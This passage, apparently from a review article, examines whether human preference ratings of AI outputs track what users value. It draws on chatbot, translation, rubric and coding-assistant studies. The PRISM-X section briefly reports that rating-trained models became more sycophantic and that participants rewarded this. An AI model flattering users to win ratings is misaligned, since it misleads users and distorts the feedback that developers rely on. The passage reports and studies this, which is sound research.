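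PRISM participants also rated how well their favourite answer had done on each attribute, and these ratings give some evidence of such inferences. Participants rated answers as more factual and informative when they were longer than the alternatives, and as more helpful when they had more lists and headings. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual they rated an answer.

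However, the links were weak. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rise of only 0.09 standard deviations in perceived factual content. The survey item also combined "factual" with "informative", and a longer answer can be more informative without being more accurate.

### Stated priorities and ratings

If people know what they value, those who give an attribute a higher priority should reward it more. Chen and colleagues first tested this with the text measures. When a participant's relative priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching text measure averaged 0.09 rating points higher (standard error 0.08). This difference is indistinguishable from zero, and on its own it would suggest that people have little idea what drives their ratings.

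The researchers then replaced the text measures with other people's impressions. For each model and attribute, they averaged how well a random half of the participants thought the model's answers had done, then tested these averages on the other half. Stated priorities did predict higher ratings for models that others perceived as strong on the same attribute. The table gives the results, in rating points, from a regression that included both kinds of measure.

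| Attribute | Change in weight on text measure | Change in weight on others' impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Writing quality | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Range of viewpoints | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Factual content | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Creativity | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Own values | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.85 |

A simple lack of self-knowledge can't explain this pattern. If participants had moved the sliders without knowing what they valued, their priorities would not have matched strangers' impressions of particular models. The match was also specific to the attribute. When the researchers tested the impressions alone, the mean was 0.93 with each priority paired with impressions of the same attribute, and −0.06 with impressions of a different one.

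The low figures for creativity and personal values also make sense, because strangers are poor judges of whether an answer reflects someone else's values. Both figures are small enough to be due to chance.

Poor text measures probably explain part of the original null result, but perhaps not all of it. Two of the measures, for coherence and for phrases that signal several viewpoints, corresponded to what participants perceived, but people who prioritized those attributes more did not clearly give the measures more weight. The estimates were 0.13 and 0.10, with standard errors of 0.26 and 0.21, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

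Others' impressions also have a statistical advantage, because averaging over many people removes noise. These impressions cover only answers that participants had picked as favourites. Models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the rest (an average correlation of 0.92). After the researchers removed this shared component, the mean fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. They decided to compare the measures after writing their analysis plan, so the result needs confirmation on new data.

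The result also doesn't show that the impressions were correct. Suppose long answers seem well informed to everyone. A participant who values facts will favour models that write long answers, and other people will agree that those models are factual. Her stated priority, her ratings and other people's impressions would all be consistent, even if the models got facts wrong.

### Asking about length

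The survey had no question about length, but participants could comment on it in their feedback after each conversation. Using word-matching rules, Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones.

People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The estimated weight was 6.16 points lower for someone who asked every time than for someone who never asked, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. But hardly anyone asked every time. Someone who asked in one conversation out of five would have a weight about 1.2 points lower, or roughly 4.3.

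The association was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people were not just describing a choice they had already made. Users' relative priorities for the seven attributes added no detectable information about the weight they put on length. A developer who wants to know how long answers to a user should be would probably learn more by asking about length than by asking how much the user values helpfulness.

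An independent reader confirmed about three-quarters of the requests that the word-matching rules detected, but the rules seem to have missed around four-fifths of all requests.

Participants also rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice of a favourite. These stated reasons matched their impressions of the answer much more closely than they matched its measured features. Someone who says "I chose this because it was factual" may therefore be accurately describing an impression without knowing that the answer's length contributed to it. But participants gave their reasons and impressions together, after the conversation, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

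### Predicting one person's choices

People differed in how much weight they gave to length. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would tend to score a longer answer lower than an otherwise similar shorter one.

Information about a person nevertheless did little to help predict their choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the largest improvement from any kind of personal information was 0.13 percentage points. Adding people's stated priorities produced no detectable gain, and adding demographic information made predictions worse. A more flexible model with no personal information gained 1.11 points.

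The median participant had only six conversations, which is too few to estimate individual weights. Separate estimates of each person's weights from two halves of the conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations in which people really did differ gave correlations almost as low. The small gains therefore don't show that people want the same things.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected more choices from each person. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then each chose the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs of literary passages, mostly by human authors. Three readers judged each pair and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (an average kappa of 0.14). Models trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Adding the survey answers did not necessarily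 improve the predictions, and the researchers concluded that stated preferences had limited value for predicting choices.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the comparison favours the personal models. Chung and colleagues tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training and reported its best result on the test pairs. Someone who guessed at random on ten pairs, and repeated this ten times, would average 74% on their best attempt. Successive rounds of training resemble one another, so picking the best round must inflate accuracy by less than this, but the effect could still be large. The models that used survey answers had test sets of several hundred pairs, where picking the best round inflates accuracy much less.

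The survey also asked about qualities such as a gripping plot, which a 150-word passage can hardly show. As in PRISM, a weak link between what people say they value and what they choose may arise partly because the questions don't suit the material.

### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025. Each person saw the description of desired AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That figure probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because people may be inclined to endorse their own words. Nearly half of the participants edited the text when given the chance, though usually only slightly.

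Participants then talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model. Kirk and colleagues had trained another on the pooled PRISM ratings and a third on those ratings with an adjustment for each individual. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. When participants chose between the four opening answers, the results were:

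| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Trained with individual adjustment | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Unmodified | 22.0% |
| Given a written description | 17.7% |

Answer length may explain why the models with descriptions did worse, so the result doesn't establish that ratings reveal what people want and descriptions don't. These models wrote the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters compared with 355 for the trained models. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the models with descriptions no longer had a statistically significant disadvantage in choices and rankings.

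Many of the descriptions also contained only demographic facts. Models given those descriptions averaged 52 out of 100, while models given a summary that included the participant's stated preferences averaged 59. The unmodified model also averaged about 59, judging by the gap between its average and that of the individually adjusted model. The summary therefore seems to have made little difference, at least with the small open models in this experiment.

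Training on ratings also made the models' answers more specific, more sycophantic and more friend-like, according to an automated grader. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of each trait, even after adjustment for length. A one-point increase on the grader's ten-point scale was associated with a participant rating 4.88 points higher for specificity, 2.25 points higher for sycophancy and 1.11 points higher for friend-like behaviour.

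### Misjudging one's own reasons

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) showed 50 people pairs of workplace emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. The participants did not see or rate any AI output.

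Participants chose help mainly for emails that took effort to answer. Effort correlated at 0.597 with how often people preferred help for an email, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. A rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from the choices.

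The figures are less dramatic than the complete inversion Lai and colleagues describe. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, a difference that could easily arise by chance among 50 people. With only 16 emails, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. The more accurate set of weights correctly predicted 27 more of the 750 choices than the other set, and it came from those same choices.

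Urgency may also affect people's choices in opposite ways. One person may want help with urgent emails to save time, while another prefers to write them herself because a mistake would have serious consequences. Both could truthfully rank urgency as the most important factor, yet their choices would cancel out in the average.

The participants' explanations are also ambiguous. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave at the time and in 66% of their later reflections. Lai and colleagues infer that people overstate urgency in retrospect, perhaps because it sounds more professional than avoiding effort. But the reflections covered 2.8 themes on average and the immediate reasons about one, so urgency's share of all themes rose only from about 20% to 24%. The study gives some reason to doubt people's accounts of their choices, but doesn't show that those accounts are backwards.

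### Which standard should count

Suppose the baker says that accuracy matters most to her, chooses response A, which is well formatted but wrong, and later wishes she had chosen response B. Her choice conflicts with both her stated priority and her later judgement. To test whether ratings detect what users value, researchers have to decide whether to compare the ratings with users' stated priorities, their choices or their later judgements.

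Stated priorities can include qualities that a user can't see in a response, such as whether it is true. They also apply to many answers, and the PRISM-X participants' priorities were mostly unchanged after two years. But people can say that everything is important, and a list of broad attributes may leave out something they care about, such as length. Two people who both rate the importance of accuracy at 90 may differ in how much extra reading they would accept for a more accurate answer.

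People have to make such trade-offs when they choose, and their choices can reflect qualities they find hard to describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million votes, prizes and editorial decisions about texts in seven fields. They compared predictions from written criteria with predictions from models trained on the texts. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in some other tasks. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is unspoken expertise, but a list of stated priorities would probably miss it.

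Lai and colleagues also favour choices, arguing that writing assistants should learn from the suggestions users accept rather than from settings pages. However, different kinds of behaviour can point to different favourites. In PRISM-X, the model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they explicitly preferred in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Even explicit judgements varied, with participants ranking their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of cases.

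A more basic objection is that a choice shows what someone values only if she knows what she is choosing. The baker chose response A because she thought it was correct. A researcher who concluded that she values headings more than accuracy would be mistaking a false belief for a preference. In the lens model, too, a person can have the right aim and rely on the wrong cue.

Judgement after reflection avoids this mistake. By this standard, the better answer is the one a user would prefer if she had the relevant facts and time to think. Telling the baker the areas of the two pans informs her without changing her aims. Reflection could also help with flattery, which someone may enjoy at the time and later wish the model had left out. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar concern when they ask over what period people prefer the models they rated highly in short sessions.

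Reflective judgements are expensive to collect, and someone has to decide which facts to give users and when they have thought enough. Reflection can also introduce errors. If Lai and colleagues are right about why people emphasise urgency, people given more time to think may offer more respectable reasons rather than truer ones. For example, a user might reject a friendly tone that she had enjoyed and that did her no harm.

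The best standard probably depends on the attribute. Users can see an answer's length and tone, so their choices are good evidence of what they like, and asking them directly can help. They often can't tell whether an answer is accurate, so their choices mainly show which answer seems accurate. Researchers can use users' stated priorities to establish that they want the truth, then fact-check the answers to find out which one provides it.

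None of these studies asked people to judge the same responses again after learning more about them. A researcher could have raters score two responses, show them a reliable fact-check and ask them to score the responses again. A control group would score the responses twice without seeing the fact-check, to show how much scores change on a second rating. Any additional change in the group that saw the fact-check would show how much the original scores had depended on mistaken beliefs about accuracy.

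## Comparisons of raters and rating procedures

If two groups of people judge the same outputs and reach different verdicts, the difference must come from chance, the people, the time they had, what they saw or the question they answered. Researchers in machine translation have made such comparisons for years. Saphra and colleagues warn that simply asking people for their preferences repeatedly produced poor feedback in that field, rewarding superficial properties.

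WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, hosts the field's best-known contest and has changed the contest's rating method several times. Raters scored accuracy and fluency on five-point scales in 2006, ranked competing translations from 2008 to 2016, and scored translations on a continuous scale from 2017.

### Scoring by errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, scored translations using a version of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. Professional translators highlighted every error in a segment of text, named its type and marked it as major or minor. A segment lost 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error and 0.1 for each minor punctuation error. A segment too garbled to analyse lost 25 points, the maximum.

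Suppose a German recipe calls for halving the batter. Translation A reads smoothly but renders "halve" as "double". Translation B gets "halve" right but has two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma. A loses 5 points for one major error, while B loses 2.1 for three minor ones, so B scores higher.

If a major error counted for only 2 points, A would be slightly better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. That statistical reason doesn't show how many awkward phrases a reader would accept to avoid one wrong instruction. For the systems they studied, the choice hardly mattered, because counting only major errors produced almost the same ranking.

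### Professionals and crowd workers

Those systems competed at WMT in 2020, so the results for particular systems are out of date. The design is still useful because it separates the effect of the raters from that of the procedure. Crowd workers and professional translators both scored the translations from 0 to 6, and other professionals marked errors in the same translations. For each set of ratings, the table shows how many pairs of entries, including human translations, were ranked in the opposite order to the professionals' error scores. The counts are based on the published rankings.

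| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original ratings | 16 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

Professionals produced nearly the same ranking whether they gave a score or marked errors. For Chinese to English, using crowd workers instead changed the ranking far more, and the resulting order was only a little better than chance. The crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked them first and second with both methods. Noise explains some of this difference, because three professionals but only one crowd worker scored each segment.

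For English to German, crowd workers reversed only 4 system pairs, while WMT's original raters, who were researchers and translators for this language pair, reversed 16. Careless crowd workers alone therefore don't explain the results. WMT had collected only about one rating for every two segments, and different systems' ratings covered different documents, which probably caused some of the reversals in its ratings.

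Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. They base this on rankings of a German version that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, and crowd workers ranked it fifth. But WMT's researchers and translators ranked it last, so if a preference for literal wording is the explanation, crowd workers are not the only raters who have it.

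Professional translators also differ in strictness. Among the six who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. The best and worst machine systems were only 0.82 points apart. These differences did not distort the ranking much because each translator marked all ten versions of the documents they received.

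### Longer reading and stricter selection

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that WMT's later raters also missed many errors. Two new groups rated the human translation and the output of seven leading machine systems from WMT's 2024 English to Russian contest. In-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English, used WMT's rating method. Thirteen professional translators who had passed tests and interviews used a new method with five grades of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

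| Raters | Median minutes per segment | Errors marked per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.46 | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 | 4.66 | 1.74 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter even more than the rating method, because their in-house evaluators found about five times as many errors as WMT's annotators with the same method. However, the in-house evaluators also took over four times as long, had guidelines with extra examples, and saw eight translations of each segment together. Dividing average errors by median minutes gives a crude rate of about 1.1 errors a minute for WMT's annotators and 1.4 for the in-house evaluators, so the extra time alone could account for much of the difference.

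The professional translators spent more than twice as long as the in-house evaluators but found hardly any more major errors. Nearly all the additional errors they found were minor, including 0.33 per segment in the lowest grade, which covers problems that even native speakers might overlook. Annotators who mark more errors are also not necessarily more accurate, since a strict annotator may mark wording that others would accept.

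Five of the six researchers work at Yandex, whose translation system was among those ranked. Its rank on overall scores changed little in the new ratings. It was fifth with WMT's annotators, fourth with the in-house evaluators and fifth with the professionals.

The scoring formula can also affect the result, even when the same professionals rate the same translations. On the average of accuracy and fluency scores, the human translation and a machine system called Dubformer were nearly equal, at 83.94 and 83.87 out of 100. On error points, where lower is better, Dubformer was clearly ahead, with 8.21 to the human translation's 9.38. Popov and colleagues infer that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still writing less fluently. If so, the better choice would depend on whether the user needs accuracy, as in a contract, or fluency, as in a novel, and a single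 score would not separate the two.

### One translation at a time or several

WMT now uses a simpler form of error marking for most languages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators highlighted major and minor errors without naming their types, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. WMT ranks systems by these scores, and marking errors first makes annotators look for them before scoring. WMT used the full MQM method for two language pairs.

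Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic measures in all but one language pair, yet did considerably worse when people judged it.

For the November 2026 conference, WMT (2026) plans to show annotators several translations of the same text together. This brings back the direct comparison that WMT gave up after 2016, but annotators will probably still score each translation. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method with professional translators, who judged ten English-to-Japanese translations of 97 segments. Some screens showed one translation and others up to four.

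| Measure | One translation | Three together |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 77.8 seconds | 53.7 seconds |
| Average gap between two raters' scores | 20.0 points | 17.0 points |
| Average gap when one rater scored the same translation twice | 9.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Raters who judged three translations together saved time, presumably because they read the source text only once. They also agreed better with one another, and the improvement was larger than chance would explain. But they were no more consistent with themselves, and they marked fewer errors, although one argument for the method is that a mistake in one translation helps people notice mistakes in the others.

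Some of the improvement in agreement may come from a narrower range of scores. The average scores of the best and worst translations were 22.4 points apart when raters saw one translation at a time and 18.7 points apart when they saw three. If all the scores are closer together, raters differ less even if their opinions don't change. But showing three translations at once did not make the ranking less dependable, since rankings from part of the data matched the full ranking about equally well with either layout.

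Seeing translations together also affects the standard that raters apply. Zouhar and colleagues found that raters scored a translation very slightly lower when a much better one was on the same screen. The effect is too small to matter for most rankings, but even a score on a fixed scale depends a little on the other translations shown with it.

### Written rubrics

Zouhar and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which professionals saw one translation at a time, with either WMT's existing instructions or a new version. The new version had clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a colour-coded scale with a rubric, a written description of what each range of scores means. With it, the average gap between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and raters marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 but took about 10% longer. Because the three changes came together, the test can't show how much the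 rubric contributed.

The descriptions also define quality by how much revision a translation needs. A score of 65 to 80 means that it needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means that it is usable only after substantial revision. This suits a publisher who will correct the text, but a traveller reading a translated menu won't revise it and may be happy with a version in the lower range.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics on a much larger scale to judge whether chatbot answers read as if a native speaker had written them. It covered 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties. For each prompt, at least three native speakers from the region scored each of two answers from 1 to 5. Each prompt tested one of four attributes: fluency, tone, tone suited to the local culture, or factual accuracy about the place.

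Annotators agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. Agreement was highest for tone, at 0.86, although tone may seem the most personal of the four attributes. Whitehouse and colleagues say their instructions made the ratings less subjective, but they also screened annotators with tests and had experts give them feedback. They don't report a comparison group without rubrics, so we don't know how much the rubrics contributed to agreement among the annotators.

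For automated judges, adding a rubric raised the share of pairs in which the judge's scores matched the human preference by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the judge saw one answer at a time, and by about 1 point when it saw both. Showing both answers together helped much more, raising GPT-4.1's agreement, for example, from 41.7% to 59.2%. People may well benefit from side-by-side presentation too, as the translators' better agreement suggests, but the gain for automated judges can't be used to estimate how much.

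High agreement can also come from asking a narrower question. If raters only had to judge whether an answer gives the correct areas of two cake pans, they would agree almost perfectly, but their ratings wouldn't show which answer was more useful to the baker. A rubric for tone can also produce high agreement without showing which answer is more useful. One MENLO prompt comes from someone who feels lost and has been "stuck in neutral for weeks". If the rubric favours warm and insightful replies, trained raters will consistently reward them, even if that person would have preferred two practical suggestions.

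### Separate questions for each attribute

Another way to find out why raters prefer an output is to ask them about several attributes separately. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruited samples are better than volunteers such as Arena's.

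In one study, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about a topic of their choice. Each participant had to send at least three messages, and every message went to both models. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and which model was better overall.

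Only 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may give people too little to judge safety by. For example, someone who asks for a cake recipe rarely learns how a model would respond to a dangerous request. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers recommend testing qualities like safety with conversations designed to bring them out.

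Participants aged 18 to 34 called a tie on task performance in 32% of comparisons, but called an overall tie in only 9.7%. In at least 22% of comparisons, therefore, they chose an overall winner without thinking that either model had done the task better. For participants aged 55 and over, the corresponding figures are 39% and 12.5%, so the share is at least 26%. All age groups called fewer ties on communication style (17–20% of comparisons). Participants may often have chosen by style when task performance seemed equal, though the tie rates alone can't prove it.

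Models also ranked differently depending on which question raters answered. Grok 3 came second of 28 models on task performance but eighth on both style and smoothness. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second on smoothness, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust and safety. The trust and safety ranks are less certain than the others because 65% of comparisons on that question were ties, but the differences between rankings could still help a buyer who cares more about reasoning than about conversation.

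The separate answers may not be independent, because a good overall impression of a model can affect all of them, much as a bad one seems to have affected the error marks in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. HUMAINE's participants can't have copied their overall verdict onto every question, because the tie rates differed. But when they named a winner on trust, they may partly have been choosing the model they liked. If that happened often, a model could gain points for trustworthiness by improving its tone.

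### Checking aids

Raters can miss fewer errors if they have help finding them. In translation, researchers have given annotators machine-generated error marks to correct. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites an experiment in which this revealed missed errors, improved the annotations and cut the time they took by up to 12%.

Automatic evaluators often mark errors incorrectly. In WMT's 2025 test, the best ones scored only 9–13% on a measure of how well they identified the exact characters in error. Human annotators scored 47%, so even they often disagreed about where an error began and ended. Raters who start from a machine's list of errors may accept its false alarms or search less carefully for errors it missed. A fair test of whether such lists help raters therefore needs texts whose errors the researchers already know.

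Even a perfect aid would only help raters notice errors. They would still have to decide how much each error matters compared with a response's strengths.

### Expert or intended user

When an expert and an ordinary reader disagree about a translation, whose judgment to follow depends on the kind of error. People usually read a translation because they don't know the original language. A Russian reader can't see that "double the batter" should have been "halve the batter" but would want to know, so a professional translator who catches the mistake serves the reader's interests. Readers are better placed to say whether an awkward phrase bothers them, so the minor errors that Popov and colleagues' professionals added may or may not matter to readers.

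The same question applies to chatbot answers. In the study of long-form answers mentioned earlier, experts recognised false claims better than crowd workers did, so their judgement of accuracy is the better guide to what a lay questioner needs. The experts also cited completeness more often, but a lay questioner might reasonably disagree with them about that, since an answer that satisfies a specialist can be too long or technical for her. However, the MultiPref experts' weaker preference for length suggests that expertise doesn't always lead people to prefer more detail.

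About 13% of HUMAINE's conversations concerned health, and most participants probably couldn't check the models' medical advice. A doctor could judge whether the advice was safe, and the participant could judge whether it was clear enough to follow. A good evaluation would ask each of them only about what they can assess.

In fiction, by contrast, the reader is the intended user, and there is often no hidden fact for an expert to catch. Editors using a shared rubric might agree about literary passages far more than Chung and colleagues' readers did, but a reader who preferred a passage the editors rejected wouldn't be wrong.

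MENLO's raters were native speakers, which made them both experts and likely users for many of the prompts. In one prompt, a user asks how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering, and local people know what sounds natural. In another, a visitor staying with a host family over a holiday asks which preparations to help with. Local raters can tell whether the answer is right, but they already know the customs, so they may not notice if it leaves out something the visitor needs explained.

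## Whether preferred responses serve users better

Raters usually compare two responses, such as two answers to a baking question, without finding out which works better in practice. The strongest test of whether ratings measure quality that users value is to record which responses people prefer, separately record what happens to users who rely on those responses, and see whether the two agree.

### Preferences and outcomes for the same responses

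Suppose 1,000 bakers read both answers about the pans, and 600 prefer response A, which is well formatted but wrong. A researcher gives each baker one answer at random to follow, regardless of her preference. Of the bakers who follow A, 20% bake a good cake, compared with 90% of those who follow B. Among the 500 bakers who get the answer they preferred, 300 follow A and 200 follow B, so 60 + 180 = 240 (48%) bake a good cake. Among the 500 who get the other answer, 200 follow A and 300 follow B, so 40 + 270 = 310 (62%) do. Getting the preferred answer therefore lowers the chance of success by 14 percentage points.

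Without the random assignment, experienced bakers might choose the short answer and bake good cakes whatever it said. The method also allows for people who need different things. If half the bakers want short answers and half want long ones, the vote is tied, but getting the answer each baker prefers can still raise the success rate.

The result depends on which outcome the researcher records, and each one misses something.

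| Outcome | For the baker | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The cake turns out well | Effort, luck, and success despite bad advice |
| Time | Minutes until the cake is in the oven | Whether the cake was any good |
| Correct decision | She bakes two batches | Anything that matters on questions with no known answer |
| Later satisfaction | Her opinion of the answer the next day | Harm she never notices or blames on something else |
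| Continued use | She returns with another recipe | Whether she came back because of price, habit or a lack of alternatives |

Outcomes also take a lot of work to collect. If 90% of people succeed with one response and 80% with another, a study needs about 200 people per response to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person has to do the task rather than just read two responses and rate them.

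Noise in either measure makes the two agree less than they should. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.4 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.6, the measured correlation between them would be only 0.49 even if the underlying quantities were perfectly correlated. A weak correlation therefore does not by itself show that people prefer the wrong things.

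### Programmers' choices and their working time

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of measure for coding assistants. In the study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, spent 35 minutes on short programming tasks. Some worked without an assistant, and the rest used one of seven, which either autocompleted their code or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, except for a GPT-4o group they added later. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

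The study recorded preferences in three ways: how often participants accepted a suggestion, how often they copied code from a chat reply, and how helpful they rated the assistant afterwards, from 1 to 10. The table covers the three types of model that appeared in both forms. Participants without an assistant averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness |
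|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |

GPT-3.5 came first of the three models on every measure of preference and outcome. For the other two, preferences did not match outcomes. Participants finished tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama model, but accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it lower.

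Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but a comparison of three models can't establish that. Ranking the models by preference and by performance gives the same order for two of the three pairs, and unrelated rankings would agree at least that well half the time. The preference for CodeLlama-7b over CodeLlama-34b could also be due to chance, since the differences in acceptance and copying were not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence for a difference in speed, as chat users with the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. The study therefore gives good evidence that participants' choices did not reflect a useful difference, and weaker evidence that participants preferred the worse assistant.

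No participant in the study used more than one assistant, so each rating judged an assistant on its own rather than against another. Someone who had tried both CodeLlama models might have noticed which one saved time.

Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. In the autocomplete group, participants complained in 54% of responses that it lacked context, for instance because it suggested code in the wrong programming language, compared with 32% and 28% for the other two models. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two. The delay had no significant effect on participants' performance, but waiting is unpleasant, and a user might reasonably prefer a faster assistant even if she finishes at the same time. Preferences can therefore differ from a measured outcome because that outcome leaves out something users value.

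Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although the two led to similar performance. Here also, measuring time can't show whether chat made the work less tiring or only seemed more impressive.

The highest-rated assistant did not save the most time either. GPT-4o in chat scored 6.9 for helpfulness and GPT-3.5 in chat scored 6.3, but their users' completion times did not differ significantly. With about 30 people per group, the margin of error for this comparison is over a minute per task, so the study could have missed a worthwhile gain. No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks completed, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short for the time savings to add up.

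All the models are now old, and developers may have fixed several of the faults that participants complained about. The participants' requests are still informative because Arena voters tend to favour longer responses, while these programmers complained about the time it took to read them. One wanted the assistant to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only". Extra explanation may seem thorough to someone comparing two answers but slow down someone trying to finish a job.

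### What users keep

Acceptance is a poor measure of a suggestion's value, partly because programmers often accept code just to see it properly laid out, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether each accepted suggestion remained in the program unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained unchanged more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the results for working time.

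Suppose programmers keep half the suggestions they accept from CodeLlama-7b and 90% of those they accept from CodeLlama-34b. At the study's acceptance rates, they would keep 4.5 of every 100 suggestions from either model, but they would accept and then remove another 4.5 from the smaller model and 0.5 from the larger one. The smaller model would have the higher acceptance rate only because programmers wasted more effort on suggestions they later removed.

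Survival has its own weaknesses. Code that is still there after a minute may contain a bug, and a useful suggestion counts as lost if the programmer changes one variable name. But survival reflects information the programmer didn't have when she accepted the suggestion.

The benefit also varied with the task. Across all assistants, participants spent 26.3% less time on data manipulation and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, a single helpfulness rating at the end averages over tasks where the assistant helped and tasks where it slowed participants down.

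### Benchmarks are not outcomes

Researchers sometimes check preferences against benchmark scores because benchmarks cost much less than studies that follow users. In the programming study, models with higher scores on HumanEval, a set of coding problems with automatic tests, tended to save people more time, but the size of the gain was harder to predict from the scores. In chat, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

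For voice assistants, benchmarks were weakly related to preferences. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) paid 484 people to speak to six systems and compare the systems' written answers, two at a time. None of 20 benchmarks closely matched the ranking from the 7,500 votes. The best match had a rank correlation of 0.33, equivalent to putting 10 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the votes. Two unrelated rankings of six systems would agree at least that well about 23% of the time.

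Li and colleagues judge the benchmarks against users' votes and conclude that the field needs better benchmarks, whereas Mozannar and colleagues judge preferences against working time and conclude that the field needs better signals than preferences. The voice study has no equivalent of working time, so the mismatch between its votes and the benchmarks can't show which measure is wrong. The benchmarks may well have tested the wrong skills, since some concerned the speaker's emotions or age, while users asked for knowledge in half of a sample of their queries. But a system could also win votes with a detailed answer that was false. In a sample of the reasons people gave for their votes, 31% mentioned the level of detail and 11% mentioned accuracy.

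### Judging an answer after acting on it

A researcher can also ask people to rate an answer again after they have used it. The baker might give response A 85 points when she reads it and 10 after the batter overflows. The second rating reflects evidence she could not have had before. It can still be unfair, because her cake might fail for a reason unrelated to the answer, such as a faulty oven. Random assignment helps here too, since faulty ovens should be about equally common among the people who follow each answer.

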